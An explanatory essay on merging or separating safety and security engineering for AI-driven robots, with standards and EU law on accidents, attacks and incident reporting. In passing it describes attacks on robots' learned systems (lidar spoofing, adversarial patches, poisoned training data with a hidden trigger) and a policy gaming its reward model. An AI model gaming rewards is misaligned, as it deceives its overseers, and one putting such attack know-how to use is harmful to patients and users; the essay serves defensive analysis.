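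The words "joint presence" make this more than a matter of terminology. With a healthy brake, the hospital robot needs 0.7 metres to stop from one metre per second. Suppose a visitor with a laser can hide a patient until the robot is 0.8 metres away. The robot still stops in time, so the security team records a harmless attack. Now suppose a worn brake lengthens the stopping distance to 0.9 metres. The robot normally sees people from much further away, so the safety team records a tolerable fault. But if the visitor uses the laser on a robot with a worn brake, the robot hits the patient.

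A definition is more useful if somebody can measure whether a robot meets it, and Feng and colleagues propose a measure for each of the four qualities.

The proposed measures of *controllability* are the share of time in which the robot satisfies a control barrier function, such as the rule that slows it down near people, and how fast its hardware safeguards react. But if a laser erases a patient from the robot's data, the robot's log will record that it followed the rule even as it drove into her. Testers therefore have to measure the true distance between the robot and people with their own equipment. They also have to report results under attack separately, because a combined score would depend on how many test runs included a laser.

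*Recoverability* is the easiest to test. Engineers deliberately cause a fault, then record how often the robot reaches a safe condition and how long it takes. These results can be too optimistic for attacks, because an attacker can interrupt the recovery. A robot that needs ten seconds to recover from a laser flash may never recover if the attacker flashes it every five seconds.

*Interpretability* means that engineers can trace a movement back to the inputs that caused it. It's less clear how to quantify this. A perfect trace might show that the robot kept driving because its lidar readings showed an empty corridor, and that trace would be correct whether a stray reflection or an attacker's laser caused the readings.

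The *alignment* measure counts the tasks a robot completes according to a reward model, a program that scores how well behaviour fits what people want. A policy may learn to exploit flaws in that program, as OpenAI's simulated hand fooled its human judges.

So testers can measure much of the definition, but not with one number. The four sources of trouble can occur in 15 combinations, and measuring four qualities in each would give 60 results. No manufacturer is likely to test every combination, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them. The manufacturer would need accident records to pick the likely combinations of faults and a threat model to pick the combinations an attacker could arrange. The unified definition is still a useful reminder to test some combinations that neither team would have tried alone.

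### The case for two perspectives

Qi and colleagues also want safety and security in one risk management programme, but argue that it should keep the two perspectives distinct. Safety specialists mostly look at accidental harm to people and society, while security specialists protect particular properties of the system from attackers.

Supporters of two frameworks also argue that safety and security work require different expertise. Studying how tired nurses use a robot requires knowledge of working conditions and human error, while testing the robot's network requires practice in thinking like an intruder and breaking defences that looked sound. A few people can do both well, but a manufacturer that writes one job description for both may hire someone who is good at only one.

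Safety and security specialists also draw different conclusions from the same test. In security research, a single adaptive attack that gets past a defence can be enough to discredit it. Qi and colleagues warn that this can lead people to dismiss cheap measures that prevent accidents. Suppose the hospital puts floor markers at blind corners to make the robot slow down. Anyone could peel one off, so a security reviewer might reject them. But if they prevent half the collisions at those corners, the hospital should use them, as long as nobody counts them as protection against an attacker.

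Governments and funders often separate safety from security. In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and how crews operate them, while security rules cover passenger screening, cockpit doors and armed guards. In AI research, the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded such work through its GARD programme. The division isn't necessarily wise just because it is common, and a researcher who wanted to study laser attacks and worn brakes together might have struggled to fit the proposal into either programme.

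Nuclear power offers a better reason to separate safety from security. Countries have negotiated the two separately, and American officials often found it easier to share safety technology with other countries, because details of security measures could reveal weaknesses in their own security. Hospital robots raise the same problem. A hospital that finds its robots misjudge glass doors should tell every other hospital at once, but telling everyone about an unpatched way into the robots' network would help attackers as well. A single reporting system would have to handle these reports differently. The separation in the nuclear field also has drawbacks, and Qi and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested closer cooperation between the safety and security communities.

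Qi and colleagues worry mainly that security will be overlooked when people use "safety" loosely. Academics might call for rules on "AI safety" and assume that these cover attackers. Officials who are used to separate fields might then write rules that cover only accidents. As evidence of a similar imbalance among developers, the researchers cite Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security.

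Counting words is a crude test, though. Meta had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2 before releasing it, so the company hadn't ignored hostile users. But a reader of the Llama 2 report would still have trouble finding out how well the model withstood a determined attacker, and a hospital would need to know this about its robot.

Eames and Moffett argued against merging in 1999, in a paper that Torkildson and colleagues quote. They feared that a combined analysis would leave developers understanding their system less well and studying each property less thoroughly. They also thought that it "might actually hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve". This could easily happen with the hospital robot. A merged team might write that staff must be able to stop the robot reliably, and everyone would agree. Working separately, a safety engineer would have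 written that anyone can stop it and a security engineer that only authorised people can, which would have made the conflict obvious when the two requirements were compared.

### What separate teams miss

That argument assumes that someone considers both sentences together. Separate teams may not compare their requirements until late in the project, and some hazards may not appear in either team's work.

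Doctored training data could go undetected in this way. The security team checks that each update has a valid signature, but the manufacturer has unknowingly signed the update trained on such data. The safety team tests the finished robot on ordinary deliveries, which never include the sight that triggers the dangerous movement. The robot is still dangerous even though both teams do their jobs properly. A team that starts from the unsafe movement and works back through everything that shapes it is more likely to check the training data.

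The other problem is the number of possible conflicts. Suppose the safety team writes 60 requirements and the security team writes 40. Checking all 2,400 pairs would take 40 hours at a minute per pair. If both teams had attached their requirements to a shared list of 20 commands, with three safety and two security requirements for each, they would have only 120 pairs to check within commands, which would take two hours. They would still need another way to find conflicts between requirements for different commands.

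Not every pair that interacts is a conflict. Torkildson and colleagues cite four kinds of relationship from earlier work by Piètre-Cambacédès. For the hospital robot, they could look like this:

| Relationship | Example |
|---|---|
| One depends on the other | The speed limit protects patients only if intruders can't change it |
| Each supports the other | A tamper-proof record of movements helps to explain both accidents and attacks |
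| They conflict | Anyone should be able to stop the robot in an emergency, but a stranger shouldn't be able to stop the whole fleet |
| They don't interact | The robot has rounded corners, and it encrypts patients' names |

Liew and colleagues report broad agreement that teams should find conflicts as early as possible, because those found late cost more to resolve, but they found little written about how to do so. One proposal was for safety and security analysts to work together, and another was to model both safety and security events mathematically. Their own method lays out requirements in matrices so that analysts can see which ones affect each other. They demonstrated it on a cloud service that controls home batteries.

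### Separate analyses that meet

Several methods let safety and security specialists keep their own techniques but require them to share some of the work. For example, SESAME, a European project on teams of robots, produced the *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), in which both groups start from the same description of the system and the situations in which it will work.

The two teams then follow separate processes. The safety team identifies hazards, investigates their causes and consequences, assesses the risk and writes requirements. The security team lists the components worth protecting, looks up known vulnerabilities in public databases, works out possible attacks, assesses the risk and writes its own requirements. Both sets of requirements go into the next version of the design, and the teams repeat the process.

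A shared data model connects the two paths. In this model, a security violation is a type of failure, and attack trees, which show the steps an attacker could take, have the same structure as fault trees. An engineer can therefore put "lidar cable breaks" and "intruder blocks lidar data" under the same failure and see that both lead to the same collision. SESAME tried the method on a case study with drones.

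A loss-based analysis such as STPA-Sec is also useful early on, when the robot is only an idea. The security team can't do much until someone has chosen the robot's components, because known vulnerabilities belong to particular products. A manufacturer could use STPA-Sec to discover that the brake command needs protection, then search vulnerability databases once it knows which motor controller it will buy. The databases will miss new flaws, though, and a list of software vulnerabilities probably won't include the fact that a printed patch can freeze a particular VLA.

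The shared part is weakest in how it scores risk. SESAME applies the same estimate to accidents and attacks, typically by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and sometimes difficulty of detection. Suppose that a worn brake scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and a flaw in the robot's network ranks below it at 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 because few people could exploit it. If someone then publishes a program that exploits the flaw, its likelihood may rise from 1 to 4 and its total to 60, although nothing in the robot has changed. The project planned to use its models for monitoring robots at work as well as for design, which could help to keep scores current. But a monitor on the robot won't detect that an attack has been published, so somebody has to follow such news and change the score.

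STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, joins the safety and security analyses at a different point. As Liew and colleagues describe it, the method combines STPA with STPA-Sec, adds a diagram of the physical components, and marks which safety and security constraints an attack on each component could violate. Analysts then begin the detailed security analysis with the components that affect the most constraints or the most critical constraints. If an attack on the hospital robot's Wi-Fi module could violate five constraints and an attack on a wheel sensor only one, the penetration testers would start with the Wi-Fi module.

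This makes good use of scarce specialists, and the safety team's work directly guides the security team's. But the number of constraints at stake doesn't measure how easily an attacker can reach a component. Liew and colleagues also find it unclear how STPA-SafeSec defines threats and their likelihoods, and they note that it leaves out confidentiality. A team that relied on it could therefore miss a stranger watching the robot's video.

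### Evidence on joint analysis

Studies that compare a joint analysis of safety and security with two separate ones are hard to find, so there is little evidence for either side. Most available studies compare one method with another.

Torkildson and colleagues compared three joint methods on the Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. They started with FMVEA, which involves listing how each component could fail or be attacked. They then used STPA with STPA-Sec, and finally CHASSIS, in which analysts describe how people will use a system and how each use could go wrong.

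FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a lost connection or a jammed radio. Its users can do the safety and security parts independently, so they may overlook how the two interact. STPA with STPA-Sec found more hazards that arise between components or people. In one, the dock hasn't given permission to launch because other ships are leaving, but an operator sets a launch position. CHASSIS was good at finding dangerous sequences, such as one in which an operator sends commands before finishing the safety and security checks and the boat responds late. But it relied heavily on expert judgement, so another team might get different results.

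The more thorough methods seemed to take longer. For STPA, the researchers spent 42 hours defining the losses and hazards and drawing the control structure, including 30 hours on the drawing. The first three activities in FMVEA took 18 hours. Two separate teams might each have to draw a control structure, so sharing one could save up to 30 hours, minus the extra time specialists spend in joint meetings.

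These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers warn that the methods start from such different material that direct comparisons are difficult. They also used the methods one after another on the same boat, so what they learned from FMVEA may have helped them with the other two. Because all three methods analyze safety and security together, the study can't show whether separate teams would have found fewer hazards.

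Other results don't fill this gap. Liew and colleagues cite studies in which STPA found everything that older safety methods found, and more, with less time and effort. Those studies only compare safety methods, and the claim about time doesn't fit well with the boat study, where STPA seemed slower than FMVEA. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* compares the original STPA-Sec with a modified version on a digital car key. That comparison is more useful for choosing between the two versions than for deciding whether a manufacturer should merge its safety and security teams.

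A direct test would give several pairs of teams the same robot design and the same number of hours. In half of the pairs, the two teams would work together from the start, and in the other half they would work separately and meet at the end. An outside group would first plant weaknesses in the design, including some that are dangerous only in combination, like the laser and the worn brake. If a joint pair found 12 of 20 weaknesses and a separate pair found 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. The test would therefore need many pairs of teams of experienced analysts for several weeks, which would be expensive.

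## How standards and law divide the work

Whether or not a manufacturer merges its safety and security teams, it has to satisfy rules that are already divided between the two fields. Standards contain most of the technical detail. Following them is usually voluntary, though regulators often accept it as evidence that a product is legal. European Union regulations bind manufacturers directly.

### One braking event under three standards

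If a car on a motorway brakes hard unnecessarily and the lorry behind runs into it, the standard that covers the crash depends on why the car braked.

The standard that applies to a vehicle's braking error depends on the cause. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, now in its 2018 edition, covers malfunctions in the brake electronics. ISO 21448, from 2022, applies if nothing malfunctioned but the camera mistook the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard, applies if an intruder forged the brake command.

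Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a malfunction on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, and a possible death is rated S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. If the malfunction is dangerous when a lorry is close behind, and one is close behind for 5% of driving time, exposure is E3. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. If fewer than nine in ten lorry drivers could avoid it, controllability is C3.

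A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The table gives the same result as adding the ratings, where a sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Here 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the braking function needs ASIL C.

This rating determines how rare the engineers have to make the brake malfunction, and it includes no estimate of how often it will happen. For random hardware failures, the usual target is fewer than one per 10 million hours at ASIL C and fewer than one per 100 million hours at ASIL D.

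Nobody can set such a target for an intruder, so ISO/SAE 21434 combines an attack's impact with its feasibility. The impact rating uses the same injury classes, so a possible death is "severe", and it also covers harm to finances, privacy and the car's operation. One method in the standard's annexes rates feasibility by adding up points for what the attacker needs. The second column below gives a plausible score for a forged brake command sent over the mobile network, and the third gives the score after someone has published a program that carries out the attack.

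| What the attacker needs | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | A day at most: 0 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited remote access: 0 | Unlimited remote access: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 17, medium | 0, high |

In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact with medium attack feasibility gives a risk of 4 out of 5. If publication of the attack raises its feasibility to high, the risk rises to 5, although the car is unchanged and its ASIL is still C.

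The exposure rating is misleading when engineers apply it to attacks. Suppose another malfunction could kill someone only on a narrow bridge with a lorry close behind, a situation most drivers meet less than once a year. That exposure is rated E1, so the sum is 7 and ASIL A is enough. But an intruder who can track the car's position can wait until it reaches such a bridge to trigger the malfunction. The low exposure therefore justifies spending less on preventing the fault, but not on keeping out the intruder. The injury classes also don't distinguish between one car and a fleet, so the team has to account for an attack on thousands of cars separately.

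Under ISO 21448, which has no letter grades, the manufacturer decides how much risk from the camera's mistakes is acceptable, then uses analysis and test drives to show that the car stays within that limit. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, but an attacker can cause the sort of camera mistake it is meant to uncover by projecting the image of an obstacle onto the road. A cybersecurity team can include this attack under ISO/SAE 21434, but may well overlook it if the analysis starts from the car's computers and messages, because the projector doesn't access either.

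The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity teams. EU law also makes some of the security work compulsory. New cars sold in the EU need approval under UN Regulation No. 155, which requires the manufacturer to manage cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life.

### Robot standards and deliberate interference

Feng and colleagues place ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, in a tradition that guards against random hardware failures and software faults. Both standards now also address security to some extent. Since 2010, IEC 61508 has advised a security threat analysis where malevolent or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity as far as it affects the robot's safety. It also includes the force and pressure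 limits of ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work beside people.

ISO 10218 is of little use to the hospital robot's maker because it covers industrial robots and excludes those that serve the public. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is more relevant, but its first edition dates from 2014, long before robots used language models to follow spoken commands.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, deals with functional safety and AI together. It is a technical report, which gives information and advice but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far in regarding it as a decisive departure from the historical separation of safety and security. It does discuss malicious inputs, and it usefully classifies AI technologies into those that engineers can check by existing functional safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those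 for which no method is known to be sufficient. A VLA probably belongs in the last group, at least for now. If so, the hospital robot would have to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as its speed limiter. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report.

### Corruption, faults and malice in the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Some of its provisions treat accidents and attacks together. For example, manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". A checksum on the hospital robot's speed setting would meet this duty only for accidental corruption, while an authentication code would meet it for both kinds.

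The requirements for control systems treat faults, human errors and attacks separately. Hardware faults, errors in the system's logic and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation. The system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", but only where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Read literally, this demands more protection against faults than against attackers, although engineers can't rule out every fault either. Now that the Unitree flaws are public, the maker of a similar robot would find it hard to argue that a Bluetooth attack was unforeseeable.

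A nurse who deliberately orders the robot to hurt a patient doesn't fit this list well. She hasn't made an error, and as an authorised user she may not be a third party. An authority could probably still rely on the general duty to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations, but the manufacturer should plan for dishonest staff without waiting for a court to settle the point.

Other provisions don't specify a cause. For example, losing the network connection must not create a hazardous situation, whether a router failed or someone jammed the signal. The manufacturer can test for this by disconnecting the robot from the network, without needing to know how jammers work.

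The European Commission uses a more accident-based method to decide which categories of machine need stricter assessment. The method combines the probability and severity of harm, and the Commission must consider evidence that includes past injuries, known accidents and close calls. A new kind of robot that nobody has yet attacked will appear low-risk on this evidence. Uncertainty about how to assess a new technology can put a category on the strictest list, but only if the Commission already considers the risk serious.

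The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover cars with EU type approval or machines specially designed for the armed forces or police. It may only partly cover a delivery robot that uses pavements and crosses roads. If no specific EU vehicle law applies to the robot, the regulation covers it except for the risks of travelling on public roads. EU machinery law then applies if someone's hand gets caught in the robot's lid, but it leaves a collision at a crossing to national rules.

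Balancing robots can fall when they lose power, but the regulation requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors after a normal stop. It also allows an operational stop, which keeps the power on as long as the machine monitors and maintains its standstill. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, such as making a humanoid crouch.

In 2025 ISO was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Its announced scope concerns stability and gives little indication of how the standard will treat deliberate interference. In Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework*, the functional safety engineer Sunil Doddi describes a robot that became highly unstable because it was programmed to stay balanced no matter what. Under the Machinery Regulation, software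 that makes a humanoid crouch before losing power would be a safety function, so the manufacturer would have to protect that software against both faults and intruders.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act's strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and possible measures include redundancy and fail-safe plans. It must also resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, including through doctored training data and adversarial examples. The separation makes sense because redundancy does little against a sign crafted to mislead every copy of a model.

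However, Article 15 won't apply directly to the hospital robot. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex for products regulated mainly by their own laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15 and the rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Without the Omnibus, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to comply with the AI Act's rules a year earlier.

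From January 2027 until the additions apply, the robot's manufacturer will have to protect it from intentional corruption and foreseeable malicious attempts, but no binding EU text for machinery will mention adversarial examples. A careful manufacturer would still treat a printed patch as a foreseeable attempt, because researchers have published many such attacks, but a less careful one could argue that those attacks worked only in laboratories.

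The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, covers most products that connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix any found later during a support period that is normally at least five years.

| Law | Accidental causes | Deliberate causes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Faults, logic errors and foreseeable human errors | Intentional corruption and foreseeable malicious attempts | 20 January 2027 |
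| Cyber Resilience Act | Only where they weaken the product's security | Its main subject | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Unauthorised attempts to alter use, outputs or performance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and by that date through new requirements for machinery |

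The European Union's Omnibus reduces one overlap by treating a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The manufacturer must still show that the system can handle errors and faults. Because Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, the hospital robot will probably benefit only if the Commission includes the same rule in the new machinery requirements.

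### Which rules apply to the hospital robot

Whether medical-device law applies to a robot depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, not on where it works. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products meant for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The hospital robot only transports medicines and samples between wards, so it is very likely not a medical device. If its manufacturer added a function that watched patients for signs of a stroke and advertised it for that purpose, the robot would probably become one.

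That one function would change much of the legal position, even if the wheels, arm and VLA were identical in both versions of the robot. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have security requirements of their own. Unlike machinery, medical devices also remained in the part of the AI Act's annex to which the Act applies directly. The Commission may limit duties that medical-device law already covers equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify them.

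Without the medical function, the manufacturer must next determine whether an outside body has to assess the robot. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machines with embedded systems that have "self-evolving" behaviour, use machine learning and ensure a safety function. The robot's second learned model, which predicts whether a movement will hurt anyone, might well qualify, though it is debatable whether a model that no longer learns after sale is self-evolving. The VLA is less likely to qualify because it moves the robot, while the speed limiter and distance monitor provide the safety functions.

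The Omnibus makes clear that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, which surely includes a VLA that steers a robot among patients. But the AI Act treats that AI as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. A manufacturer that removed the learned safety checker might therefore avoid both the assessment and the high-risk rules, even though the VLA would be as dangerous as before. The checker has weaknesses, but the rules shouldn't encourage manufacturers to leave it out.

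The manufacturer also has to describe the same protections more than once. A signature check on updates belongs in the cybersecurity risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, and also in the machinery risk assessment, because a bad update could remove the speed limit. By August 2028 the check will probably belong in the documentation for the new AI requirements too. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act should make it easier to meet the machinery rules on corruption, but the manufacturer has to show how one supports the other. The manufacturer can save work by keeping one file of tests and referring to it in each assessment.

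A single test result can't always serve as evidence for both safety and security. If a robot rejects 10,000 randomly damaged updates, that is good evidence that it is protected against accidental corruption. A tester checking for protection against intentional corruption has to try to forge the signature, steal the key and install an old update with a known flaw. If the file records only that the robot "passed update testing", an assessor can't tell which tests the robot passed.

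The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make the difference between an accident and an attack matter less to an injured patient. It covers products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. If an intruder exploited a defect in a robot to injure a patient, the intruder's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the intruder, if they can be found.

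### Reporting an incident before anyone knows the cause

After a collision, the manufacturer may not know for weeks whether a fault or an intruder disabled the speed limiter. Several reporting deadlines expire before then, and they start from different events.

| Who reports, and under which law | What has to be reported | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours after becoming aware |
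| Manufacturer, AI Act, and later the machinery rules that must reflect it | Serious harm that the AI system caused or is reasonably likely to have caused | 15 days after becoming aware, or 10 for a death |
| Manufacturer, Medical Device Regulation, if the robot is a medical device | A serious incident with a reasonably possible link to the device | 15 days after becoming aware, or 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health |
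| Hospital, national law under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | A significant incident that compromises its systems, services or data | 24 hours after becoming aware |

Only some of these duties apply to the robot in December 2026. If attackers exploit a flaw in its update server, the manufacturer must report it within 24 hours, even if nobody is hurt. EU law sets no comparable deadline for reporting a broken hip caused by a faulty limiter, because the AI Act's reporting rules don't yet apply to machinery. Companies must still tell the authorities when they have reason to believe that a product presents a risk, but they may not conclude this from one collision. National law may require more.

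None of the duties to report serious harm depends on intent. The duty under the AI Act depends on whether the system is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. Medical-device law goes further and requires manufacturers to report an incident even if they are unsure whether it is reportable. The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply to an unexplained collision, because someone first has to notice that the robot's security is involved. The manufacturer then has to state in its early warning about a severe incident whether it suspects malice, so it can send the warning long before it has proof.

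Suppose these rules all applied and the robot hit the patient on a Monday. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, a technician finds that an unknown file has switched off the limiter. The manufacturer has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to send an early warning to the national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and until 3 p.m. on Friday to send a fuller notification. The injury report goes to a different authority and is due by the Tuesday 15 days after the collision. If the file turns out to be a faulty update from the manufacturer, the company can correct the reports.

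If the technician had looked a month later, the security deadlines would also have started a month later, because they run from when the manufacturer becomes aware. A company that rarely examines its logs may therefore report late without clearly breaking the rule, while other hospitals keep using robots with the same flaw. The manufacturer should check for tampering after every unexplained injury, even if a mechanical cause looks more likely.

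The provider also has to preserve the evidence. Until it has told the authorities, the AI Act's reporting rules forbid it to alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but its security team will want to install a patch at once. The provider can usually preserve the evidence and patch the robot by copying its memory and logs, informing the authorities and then installing the patch, but only if it has already prepared the tools for copying.

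The Machinery Regulation will help investigators, because machines will have to collect evidence of both legitimate and illegitimate changes to their software. Manufacturers must keep records of safety software versions for five years, but data on the safety decisions of autonomous machines for only one year. If somebody discovers an intruder 14 months after a collision, investigators may be able to tell which software was running but no longer why the robot failed to brake. Both sets of records are also kept only to show the authorities that the machine meets the rules. A hospital that wants to see them after an accident should therefore write access to them, and a longer retention period for the decision data, into its purchase contract.
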